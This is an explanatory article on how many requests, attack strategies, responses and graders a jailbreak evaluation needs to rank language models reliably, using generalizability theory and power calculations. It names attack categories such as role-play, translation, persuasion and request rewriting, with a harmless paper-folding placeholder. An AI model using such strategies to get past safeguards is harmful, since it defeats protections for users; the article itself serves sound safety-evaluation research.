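# How Many Prompts and Graders a Jailbreak Evaluation Needs to Rank Models Reliably

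## What a jailbreak ranking measures and how it can go wrong

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to refuse some requests, like those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway, usually by rewording the request or surrounding it with other text. In a jailbreak evaluation, testers send disguised harmful requests to several models and rank the models by how often they comply.

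Researchers routinely treat these results as evidence that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that they often don't support that conclusion. Part of the difficulty is that every test is a sample. The testers could have chosen other requests, disguises or ways of deciding what counts as compliance, and the scores would have been different. How large a test has to be depends on how much these choices change the scores, and on whether the scores change together for all the models.

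### From a request to a rank

Suppose a developer has trained its model never to explain paper folding, so that "Explain how to fold a paper crane" can stand in for something dangerous. This sentence is the *request*, which is a harmful task in plain words, before any disguise. Other names for it in papers are seed prompt, base prompt and behavior. The *target model* is the model under test.

The tester next picks an *attack strategy*, a way of rewriting a request, or adding text around it, that may get a model to comply. Role-play and translation into another language are two broad categories of attack. Applying a strategy to a request produces an *attack prompt*, which the tester sends to the target model.

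The model then writes a response. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so the same attack prompt can lead to a refusal on one try and to folding instructions on the next. Testers can remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word. Most jailbreak research does this, according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, although chatbots in ordinary use do not.

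A *grader*, which most papers call a "judge," classifies each response by whether it is harmful, in the simplest case with a yes or no. The grader may be a person but is more often another language model. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack prompts whose responses the grader marks as harmful. A lower ASR means a more resistant model, and the ranking orders the target models by ASR. Researchers have not agreed on how to define the difficulty of breaking a model, so they typically rank models by their resistance to a suite of existing attacks, as Beyer and colleagues note.

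Studies calculate ASR in different ways. Some draw one response per attack prompt, while others draw many and count a success if any of them is harmful. Drawing many makes success far easier. For example, an attack prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack, using the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, using one response per request. Such figures don't belong in the same ranking, because even a larger test would not make them comparable.

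Technical settings also affect the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same 100 requests under several defensible set-ups, varying the template that formats the conversation, the model's numerical precision and the filter on which characters the attack could use. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%.

### How the order can flip

The table below contains invented results for two target models. Each number is how many of ten responses to the same attack prompt a grader judged harmful. Both graders read the same ten responses.

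| Request | Attack strategy | Model A, grader 1 | Model A, grader 2 | Model B, grader 1 | Model B, grader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper crane | Role-play | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Paper boat | Role-play | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Paper frog | Role-play | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Paper hat | Role-play | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Paper crane | Translation | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Paper boat | Translation | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Paper frog | Translation | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
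| Paper hat | Translation | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a tester can use only two requests, one attack strategy and one grader. If the tester picks the crane and the boat, role-play and grader 1, model A has an ASR of 25% and model B has 45%, so A ranks as safer. A colleague who picks the frog and the hat instead gets 45% for A and 25% for B. If the tester keeps the crane and the boat but uses translation, A scores 45% and B 30%. If grader 2 scores the original responses, A gets 45% and B 35%. Each of these changes makes B rank as safer, though none of the choices is a mistake. Over the whole table, the two models tie at 40%.

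The ranking also depends on the number of responses drawn from each model. If grader 1's counts for the crane under role-play match the models' long-run rates, A's rate is 20% and B's is 40%. A test that draws one response from each model will then show B as weaker 32% of the time, a tie 56% of the time, and A as weaker 12% of the time.

Requests, attack strategies, responses and graders are *facets* of the test, meaning features the tester could have chosen differently. A facet can change the scores without changing the ranking. If one request is easier to get past every model by the same amount, and every model receives it, all the ASRs rise and the order stays the same. In *Generalizability Theory*, Shavelson and Webb (1981) similarly note that a difference in difficulty that is constant for all test-takers does not affect who comes first. The order can change when a facet affects some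 models more than others, which statisticians call an *interaction*. For example, switching the crane request from role-play to translation raises grader 1's count for model A from 2 to 5 and lowers the count for model B from 4 to 3. A reliable ranking has to hold despite such interactions between models and attack strategies.

### Random error and bias

*Variance* measures how spread out a set of scores is. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their average. Model B's translation counts from grader 1 (3, 3, 7 and 8) have a larger variance than its role-play counts (4, 5, 3 and 2).

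The *standard error* is the typical distance between the average score from one test and the average that an endless series of similar tests would settle on. Halving it takes about four times as many independent observations. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 150 requests of which 75 succeed. The ASR is 50%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Commonly used safety datasets contain 100 to 500 requests, so many published comparisons have roughly this much uncertainty. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation leaves out the randomness in the responses.

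Adding more requests, attack strategies or graders reduces only the error that comes from whichever of these is added. In the table, all four requests and both attack strategies scored by grader 1 alone make A look safer, at about 33% for A against 44% for B. Grader 2 scores the same responses at about 48% for A against 36% for B, which makes B look safer. A thousand further requests would not settle the disagreement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states as a general rule for benchmarks graded by language models that the variation from graders treating systems differently shrinks only with more graders, not with more test items.

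Adding graders helps when they make different errors, because those errors average out, but not when all the graders share the same fault. An error that always pushes in the same direction is a *bias*, and making the test larger does not reduce it. A biased test can even be worse when it is large, because the standard error shrinks around the wrong answer.

Beyer and colleagues found that an automated grader's uneven errors had probably distorted a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published by Guan and colleagues in 2024. On StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, the automated grader rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's (Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a published chart). If the two models were equally resistant, a gap that wide would occur in about 4 of every 1,000 such tests. Human graders rated 92% of o1's responses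 safe and 90% of Claude's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The automated grader's figure was 11.1 percentage points lower than the human graders' for Claude, but only 4.5 points lower for o1. Testing more requests with the same grader would have made o1's apparent lead look more certain. Guan and colleagues also ran larger internal tests, which Beyer and colleagues accept as sound support for the 2024 paper's overall findings.

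A grader can make one model look easier to jailbreak than another even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both comply 50% of the time and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. For one model, the grader misses more compliant responses than it wrongly flags, and for the other it does the reverse, so the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. Uneven grading seems to be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human-labeled responses, found that the accuracy of automated graders varied with the attack, the target model and the type of request.

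Requests can introduce bias too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had classified as political activities prohibited by OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, that seven cases were borderline, and that two were plainly allowed. Answering the two allowed requests still raises a model's ASR, and a longer list written in the same way would have the same defect. Testers therefore need to know which gaps in the evidence more data can fill. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticizes earlier work on red teaming, the wider practice of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, for leaving that question open.

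### Generalizability theory

Educational testing had the same problem long before language models existed. An essay score depends on the student, the topic and the marker. *Classical test theory*, the older approach, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term. An examiner can use it to find out that scores are unreliable, but not to decide whether to add topics or markers, because the error term combines the variation from both.

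*Generalizability theory* splits the error term into parts, one for each facet and each combination of facets. Most researchers trace it to *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. The book grew out of work from the 1960s, and Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, add that one could argue for roots in the 1920s. The theory starts from the idea that an observed score is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose," in a passage that Shavelson and Webb quote. The examiner wants to know the average over all the acceptable topics, markers and occasions, which the theory calls the *universe score*. For a jailbreak evaluation, the universe score is a model's average ASR over all the requests, attack strategies and other conditions that the tester's claim covers.

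The method has two steps. First, in the *G-study* (for generalizability), the tester collects data in which several facets vary at once and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in scores (the *variance components*). Then, in the *D-study* (for decision), the tester uses these components to calculate how precise a test of a different size would be, without running it. In the worked example in Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, the order of the students depends almost four times as much on the essay topic as on the marker. Adding topics therefore improves the test faster than adding markers, and going beyond three markers gains very little.

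A G-study cannot measure the effect of a facet that it does not vary. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this "the problem of one," in which the effect of a facet with a single condition blends into the other effects and biases the reliability figures. A jailbreak evaluation with one grader has this problem, so its data may look very consistent and still contain no information about how a second grader would have scored the same responses.

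Researchers have only recently applied the theory to language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses both steps on evaluation pipelines and recommends starting with a small pilot that varies the factors likely to vary in real use. It also warns that a pilot's advice depends on the prompts and graders included in it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* replaces students with AI systems as the things the test is meant to tell apart, which is necessary for ranking models.

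Under the theory, a jailbreak ranking is trustworthy if a new test would very probably put the models in the same order. The new test must use the same numbers of requests, attack strategies, responses and graders, with fresh ones taken from the same sources. A ranking can meet this demanding standard and still be wrong, because a bias shared by every such test would produce the same wrong order each time.

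Whether two models differ significantly also depends on what the tester wants to claim. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. In NIST's data on frontier models, some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider set.

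## State the claim and split the score's variance to match it

NIST's distinction between a benchmark's fixed questions and the wider set of similar ones applies to every facet of a jailbreak test. A tester who reports that model A is safer than model B might mean that it is safer only on these 100 requests under this one attack strategy, or on harmful requests in general under whatever attacks people use. The same responses can strongly support the first claim while barely supporting the second, so the tester has to write down the claim before working out how reliable the ranking is.

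### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem using a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The two percentages describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that future patients would also do better on the new treatment requires an inference from the sample to a population. Calling the treatment superior requires a further judgment that three-year survival matters more than, say, side effects or cost.

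A jailbreak ranking involves the same steps. The ASR is an *estimate*, calculated from the responses the tester happened to collect. The quantity it estimates, which statisticians call the *estimand*, is the probability that a request from some population leads to a harmful response under stated conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability through a *threat model*, which has three parts:

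- The success criteria define which responses count as harmful for a given request. They describe the verdicts of a perfect grader, which the real grader can only approximate.
- The distribution of requests is the population that the claim is about, including how common each type of request is. The tester's list is a sample from it.
- The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as which strategies the attacker uses, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can adjust the attack on the target model itself.

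Two ASRs are comparable if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing their estimands makes sense. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, no matter how many patients took part. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand.

Meeting both still doesn't help if the definition of harm is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus." A grader could apply this rule without error, and the resulting ranking would have nothing to do with safety.

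### Comparisons that more data cannot repair

The comparison by Huang and colleagues, 392 tries against one, lacks conceptual coherence. Part of a large study by Chu and colleagues has the same problem, because it gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request but the undisguised requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the undisguised requests 50 tries too, on Llama 2 7B Chat at a setting that makes responses highly random, the ASR reached 83%. The best attack in the study by Chu and colleagues had scored 88%, under a different grader.

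Papers can use the same term for different measures. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a measure that lets the attacker pick a different attack prompt for each request. Yu and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on automatically generated attacks, use it for the ASR of the single template that does best across all requests. Researchers also differ in whether they measure an attack on the requests they used to tune it or on new ones.

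Comparisons between categories of harm have a related weakness. If a model complies more with requests about adult content than with requests about crime, it may be more vulnerable there, or the adult-content requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison when both sets of requests come from what users actually send. The comparison then shows which kind of harmful response is more frequent in real use, but not that the model is generally weaker in that category.

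Validity can fail even when the estimands match. Besides the allowed political requests, Chu and colleagues' list included allowed requests under adult content, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, including adult content, undisguised requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. The choice of grader can also reverse a ranking. In results from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), a rule-based grader gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT grader gave them 64% and 36%.

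Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with the same 50 requests and compared several graders. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave translation attacks an average ASR of 96.0%, while a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions gave them 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

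Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much the conditions matter. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points. They then allowed both attacks up to five responses per request, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. Under these conditions, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points.

Chouldechova and colleagues are concerned mainly with validity and secondarily with sampling error. That order makes sense because a confidence interval describes only how far an estimate is likely to fall from its estimand, not whether the estimand is the right one.

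Giving every model the same test does not guarantee validity either. If one developer's training data included the test requests, the test no longer measures the same thing for that developer's model. Testers often cannot correct such problems afterwards unless they kept very detailed records, which is another reason to settle the claim first.

### Random and fixed facets

Once the estimands match and the measurements are valid, a tester can ask how much the ranking would change if someone repeated the test. The answer depends on what counts as a repeat. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, say that no definition of a replication is correct for every purpose. The investigator chooses which conditions may change based on how people will use the scores, and each of those conditions becomes a source of error.

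A facet is *random* if the conditions in the test stand for a larger set, so that a repeat would use new ones. It is *fixed* if the claim covers only the conditions in the test, so that a repeat would use the same ones. Suppose a developer has patched a model against one published attack and wants to know whether the patch works better than a rival's. The attack is fixed, because the claim is only about that attack. For a company choosing the chatbot that is hardest to jailbreak, attacks have to be random, because its users will also try attacks that aren't in the test.

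The threat model helps to classify each facet as fixed or random. The distribution of requests nearly always extends beyond the tester's list, so requests are random. The conditions may include one attack strategy or a range of them. The success criteria refer to a perfect grader rather than the one the tester used, so a claim about safety usually requires treating graders as random too. If the tester treats the grader as fixed, the claim covers only responses that this grader would mark as harmful.

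A tester who calls a facet random must also describe the larger set. In Brennan's essay-marking example, one investigator accepts college instructors with doctorates in English as markers and another accepts high-school teachers. Either choice is acceptable, but a reader who cares about one group should not rely on figures for the other.

The choice of graders can change the reliability coefficient a great deal. *Ask Which, Not How Good* tested nine graders on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The nine included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With a single grader from this set, the coefficient could not exceed 0.600, however many questions the test contained. When the set contained only the six current-generation graders, the limit rose to 0.798. The paper concludes that a reliability figure with no stated set of graders is "undetermined," rather than cautious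 or generous.

Testers rarely choose attacks or graders at random. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, say that the conditions, which here are the attacks and graders, should at least be representative of the larger set. This is a strong assumption for attack strategies, because testers tend to use published ones that are easy to run, and they cannot sample attacks that do not exist yet. A test can therefore probably support claims only about attacks that resemble the ones it used.

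Some testers state a broad claim and then calculate the error for a narrow one. Lee and Harris describe an investigator who wants to know whether candidates would rank in the same order with new questions on another day, but calculates reliability from a single sitting. The calculation leaves out the variation between days, so the reliability looks too high. A jailbreak tester makes the same mistake by claiming that a model resists attacks in general while giving a margin of error that reflects only the number of requests.

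### The score as a sum of effects

To see how much each facet matters, start with a single grade. Let X be 1 if a grader marks a response as harmful and 0 if not. The grade belongs to a model *m*, a request *p* (for seed prompt), an attack strategy *a*, a grader *g* and a sampled response *s*. Generalizability theory writes it as a sum:

X = μ + m + p + a + g + mp + ma + mg + pa + pg + ag + mpa + mpg + mag + pag + s + e

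μ is the overall ASR, averaged over everything the claim covers. Each single letter from *m* to *g* is one condition's average minus μ. If the overall ASR is 20% and model A's universe score is 12%, *m* for model A is −8 percentage points. If role-play attacks succeed 30% of the time across all models, *a* for role-play is +10 points.

A combination of letters stands for an interaction, the part that the simpler terms leave unexplained. Adding the figures above gives an expected success rate of 22% for role-play against model A (20 − 8 + 10). If the observed rate is 35%, the *ma* term for this pair is +13 points.

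Nguyen and colleagues' results appear to include a large interaction of this kind. According to the Qwen3 grader, persuasion attacks succeeded on all 50 requests against Vicuna and on 36% of them against Qwen3-8B. The fictional-scenario attack succeeded on 32% against Vicuna and 50% against Qwen3-8B. Chance may account for some of the second gap, which is only nine requests, but the first is far too large to be explained by chance.

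Graders can interact with models in the same way (*mg*). For the same fictional-scenario attack, keyword matching put Vicuna at 78% and Qwen3-8B at 72%, while the Qwen3 grader's scores put the two models in the opposite order.

The three-letter terms describe more specific combinations. For example, *mpa* is large when one request works unusually well against one model, but only under one attack strategy. The *s* term is the chance variation in which response the model produced, and all graders who read that response share it. The *e* term is what remains, such as a grader changing its verdict when it reads the same response again.

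For yes-or-no grades, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, shows that the split is exact for the probability of a success, with the randomness of the single yes or no added as a further term. But the scale affects how to read the interactions. Suppose a new attack multiplies every model's odds of complying by four. A model that complied 2% of the time now complies about 7.5% of the time, and one that complied 20% of the time now complies 50%. The gap has grown from 18 points to more than 42, which counts as an interaction even though the order is the same. A large *ma* component therefore shows that the gaps between models depend on the attack, but the models may still keep the same order.

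Each term has its own variance component. The component for models, σ²m, is the variance of their universe scores, which is the part a ranking is meant to detect. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the study *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* instead treats the individual item as the thing to measure, which suits questions about label quality better than questions about which model is ahead.

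### Relative error in a crossed design

In a *crossed* design, every model gets the same requests, attack strategies and graders. Suppose such a test has np requests, na attack strategies, ng graders and ns responses per attack prompt, and the tester subtracts model B's average score from model A's. The terms μ, *p*, *a*, *g*, *pa*, *pg*, *ag* and *pag* are the same in both averages, so they cancel. The result is the true difference between the models plus the *relative error*, the only error that can change their order. The relative error consists of *s*, *e* and the interactions that involve a model.

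Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n, so each component shrinks according to how many separate draws of it the test contains. A test with np requests has np draws of the *mp* term for each model. It has np × na draws of the *mpa* term, one for each attack prompt. Each attack prompt gets ns responses, so *s* has np × na × ns draws, and extra graders do not add any because they read the same responses. Only *e* shrinks with all four numbers. The relative error variance of one model's score is therefore:

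σ²mp/np + σ²ma/na + σ²mg/ng + σ²mpa/(np·na) + σ²mpg/(np·ng) + σ²mag/(na·ng) + σ²s/(np·na·ns) + σ²e/(np·na·ns·ng)

The formula has no separate term for a grader that is unusually harsh on one model's answers to one request under one attack. With a single response per attack prompt, the data cannot distinguish this four-way interaction from *e*, so *e* includes it. With several responses per prompt, a tester can estimate the two separately. Extra responses do not reduce the four-way part, so a tester who leaves it in *e* will slightly overestimate how much they help.

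The *generalizability coefficient* is σ²m, the variance due to true differences between models, divided by the sum of σ²m and the relative error variance. It ranges from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error).

The table below works through an example. The components are invented, and a real tester would have to estimate them from a pilot. The test has 100 requests, one attack strategy, one grader and one response per attack prompt.

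| Term | What it captures | Invented component | Divided by | Share of relative error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | True differences between models | 0.0064 | – | – |
| mp | Some requests suit some models | 0.010 | 100 | 0.00010 |
| ma | Some attacks suit some models | 0.004 | 1 | 0.00400 |
| mg | Graders are harsher on some models | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00100 |
| mpa | A request and attack together suit a model | 0.020 | 100 | 0.00020 |
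| mpg | A grader is harsher on a model for some requests | 0.008 | 100 | 0.00008 |
| mag | A grader is harsher on a model under some attacks | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00100 |
| s | Luck in the sampled response | 0.040 | 100 | 0.00040 |
| e | Remaining variation in grading | 0.030 | 100 | 0.00030 |

The last column adds up to 0.00708, and the coefficient is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.00708) = 0.475. The models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The typical error in a model's relative score is 8.4 points (the square root of 0.00708), slightly larger than the differences the test is meant to detect.

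Luck in the sampled response has the largest component in the table, but averaging over 100 requests removes most of it. The three terms that the test does not average at all (*ma*, *mg* and *mag*) make up 85% of the relative error, so even an unlimited number of requests would raise the coefficient only to 0.52.

A coefficient is easier to interpret as a chance of agreement. Suppose two testers each run this test with their own requests, attack and grader. If scores and errors are normally distributed, the two tests will put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a coefficient of 0.8, a common threshold for acceptable reliability, they will agree about 80% of the time.

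The coefficient also depends on which models are in the test. If these models' universe scores had a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 8, the coefficient would be 0.18 with the same errors. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* restricted its comparison to ten leading models, differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the total variance on three of its four question sets. A coefficient from a test that mixes old and new models will therefore overstate how reliably the test ranks the newest ones. Giving the error in percentage points as well avoids this problem, because that figure does not include the spread between models.

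A tester who cares only about a few named models can leave the variance between them out of the analysis. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this by treating the models as a fixed set and the questions as a random sample. In its comparison of six models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, this approach could change which ranking claims were credible, if the analyst specified the random effects correctly.

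### When models meet different conditions

In a *nested* design, each model is tested with its own requests, attacks or graders, so the terms that cancelled in the subtraction no longer cancel. If model A happens to get requests that are easier to refuse than model B's, it will look safer for that reason alone.

How much this matters depends on the facet. To extend the example, suppose that the terms without a model have invented components of 0.018 for requests, 0.010 for attacks and 0.002 for graders, and 0.006, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0016 for *pa*, *pg*, *ag* and *pag*. (All the components together now come to 0.16, which is the variance a yes-or-no grade must have when the overall ASR is 20%.)

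If each model gets its own random sample of 100 requests but the attack and grader stay the same, the coefficient falls only from 0.475 to 0.47, because 100 requests average out most of the differences in difficulty. If each model instead gets its own single attack strategy while the requests and grader stay the same, the coefficient drops to 0.26. One model may then face a stronger attack than another, and the test cannot distinguish a weak attack from a resistant model.

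Attack prompts can be nested within models even when every model faces the same attack strategy. In the rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, each of the three target models rewrote the requests used against it. A model could therefore look resistant because it is bad at rewriting. Whether this is a flaw depends on the threat model. An attacker who adapts to each target is realistic, and a claim about such an attacker includes the quality of the adapted prompts. The tester should still run the attack more than once per model, because a different run could produce better or worse prompts.

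A table of ASRs copied from different papers is the most nested comparison, because every model has its own requests, attacks and graders. The effects of these differences don't cancel when the models are compared, and the coefficient in the example is 0.24.

### Absolute error and the dependability coefficient

Some claims are about a model's score rather than its rank. For example, a developer might promise to release a model only if its ASR is below 5%. A hard set of requests would help the model pass, even though it would not change the model's place among others. The *absolute error* is the full difference between a model's observed score and its universe score, so it includes the terms that don't involve the model as well as the relative error. Replacing the relative error variance with the absolute error variance gives the *index of dependability*, or dependability coefficient.

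In Brennan's essay example, with three topics and two markers, the relative error variance is 0.09 and the absolute error variance is 0.12, which give a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.68. The gap is wider in the jailbreak example because the test uses only one attack and attacks vary a lot in strength. The absolute error variance there is 0.0203, which gives a dependability coefficient of 0.24 and a typical error of about 14 percentage points.

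The 0.24 matches the figure for the table of copied ASRs because no term cancels in either case. A tester who runs a fully crossed test can rank models with less error than the individual scores have, but loses this advantage when comparing those scores with someone else's.

The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a grader who awards 4s and 5s where another awards 2s and 3s. If both put the models in the same order, the difference makes an absolute claim less reliable but doesn't affect the ranking. A small *mg* component is evidence that graders differ only in this way.

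### The same data under a narrower claim

Now suppose the tester claims only that the models rank in this order against this attack, as scored by this grader. The data are the same, but the universe score is now each model's average ASR under that one attack and grader, over all the requests the claim covers. If a model is unusually weak against this attack, that weakness is now part of what the tester wants to measure, whereas under the broader claim it was error caused by the choice of attack.

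The *ma*, *mg* and *mag* components therefore move from the error to the universe-score variance, raising it to 0.0064 + 0.004 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.0124. The terms that involve requests remain errors because a repeat of the test would use new requests. They total 0.00108, so the coefficient is 0.0124 / (0.0124 + 0.00108) = 0.92. The same rule applies to the average over several fixed attacks, so the part that moves for *ma* is σ²ma/na.

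| What the claim covers | Universe-score variance | Relative error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and graders in general | 0.0064 | 0.00708 | 0.475 |
| Attacks in general, this grader only | 0.0074 | 0.00608 | 0.55 |
| This attack only, graders in general | 0.0104 | 0.00308 | 0.77 |
| This attack and this grader only | 0.0124 | 0.00108 | 0.92 |

The two variances add up to 0.01348 in every row. The claim changes only how much of this total counts as error.

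Both 0.475 and 0.92 are right, because they apply to different ways of repeating the test. If the tester draws 100 new requests and keeps the attack and the grader, the reliability is 0.92, and the new test will order a random pair of models the same way about 87% of the time. If the tester also changes the attack and the grader, the reliability is 0.475, and the agreement falls to the 66% given earlier. The developer checking a patch against one attack can use 0.92 if the grader is good, but the company choosing a chatbot needs 0.475.

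Testers can easily make the mistake of calculating the 0.92 but publishing the broader claim. A test with a single attack and a single grader can't separate *ma*, *mg* and *mag* from real differences between the models (the "problem of one"), so any reliability figure the tester calculates from those data alone will be close to 0.92.

Huebner and colleagues show the same shift with two markers who scored 419 pupils' texts on eight scales, such as vocabulary and spelling. The dependability coefficient was 0.89 when the scales were treated as a random sample of possible scales, and 0.95 when they were treated as fixed. The researchers warn against treating a facet as fixed just to get the higher number. The increase was modest because averaging over eight scales had already removed much of the variation. A jailbreak test with a single attack does not average over attacks, so its coefficient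 depends far more on how broadly the tester words the claim.

A bias that every grader shares can even raise the coefficient. If all the graders mistake the same model's cautious answers for harmful ones, the error becomes part of that model's universe score and can make the models look further apart than they are. In discussing biased estimates of students' ability, Lee and Harris say that if the variance of the bias enters a reliability coefficient at all, it belongs with the true-score variance and raises the coefficient. A tester can detect this bias only by checking the graders' verdicts against a more trustworthy standard, such as careful human review of responses from each model.

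## Choose how many harmful requests to test

A tester can calculate how many requests a comparison needs, and many published tests use too few to detect a gap of five percentage points. Adding requests cannot make up for using only one attack or one grader.

### The sizes in use

Beyer and colleagues (March 2025; ICML 2026) list the commonly used public sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench (400), StrongREJECT (313) and JBB-Behaviors (100). Researchers often test only part of a set, partly because a common optimization-based attack needs 256,000 passes through the target model for every request. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests.

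Even 150 requests leave a wide margin of error. If 75 of them succeed, the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, as shown earlier. Few researchers check whether a gap could be due to chance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) examined papers from the previous three years that evaluate jailbreaks by ASR and found that about 5% used statistical tests to account for variation in it.

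The comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by Guan and colleagues also used too few prompts. They claimed that o1 improved on existing models in two ways, by complying with fewer harmful requests and by wrongly refusing fewer harmless ones. The public evidence for the second part came from XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that o1 handled 232 of them correctly and Claude 222. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur in about 12% of such tests. Because the claim requires both parts to be true, the evidence from the public datasets alone is inconclusive, even if one accepts the automated grader's verdicts on the harmful requests.

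Beyer and colleagues used a test that treats the two models' results as separate samples, although both models answered the same 250 prompts. A test that compares the models prompt by prompt might have reached a different conclusion. If the models' results differed on 42 prompts, about as many as we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance stays at 12%. If they differed on only 20, with 15 in o1's favor and 5 in Claude's, it falls to about 3%. The published totals do not show how many prompts the models differed on, so evaluators should release the result for each prompt.

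### Shared and separate requests

Suppose model A's true ASR is 20% and model B's is 15%. Of all requests, 10% break only A, 5% break only B, 10% break both and 75% break neither. If both models receive the same requests, only the 15% with different results help show which model is safer.

The number of requests depends on how large a gap the tester wants to detect and how often the tester is willing to be wrong. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the *significance level*) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the *power*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that, with these settings and one response per request, becomes:

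n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true gap between the ASRs. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. V is the variance that a single request contributes to the measured gap, and it depends on the design:

- **Shared requests:** V = d − δ², where d is the share of requests on which the two models' results differ.
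- **Separate requests:** V = pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB), where pA and pB are the two ASRs.

In the example, δ is 0.05 and d is 0.15, so V is 0.1475 for shared requests and n is about 463. For separate sets, V is 0.2875 and n is about 903 for each model. Sharing the requests cuts the total number of responses from about 1,800 to about 930.

The saving comes from requests that are easy or hard for both models. If A's failures were unrelated to B's, only 3% of requests would break both, d would rise to 29%, and the shared design would also need 903 requests. A tester who has no estimate of d should plan for the larger number. Drawing several responses per request can also lower V, but only the part caused by random variation between responses.

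Medical researchers use a slightly different formula for paired yes-or-no results. Miettinen's version, given in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, yields about 459 requests for the same example, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. The significance test can matter more. The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's, which compares the number of requests that broke only A with the number that broke only B. With 463 requests, the expected counts are 46 and 23. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version has considerably less power than the standard version or the mid-p variant, so a tester who plans to use the exact conditional version needs extra requests.

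The table shows the smallest gap that a test of each size has an 80% chance of detecting, calculated by applying the formula in reverse. It assumes that the weaker model has an ASR of 20% and that, when both models are tested on the same requests, their results differ on 15% of them. The figures for 50 requests are rough because the normal approximation is poor at that size.

| Requests per model | Smallest detectable gap, shared requests | Smallest detectable gap, separate requests |
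|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 17 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 13 points |
| 159 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 6 points | 8 points |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 5 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 5 points |

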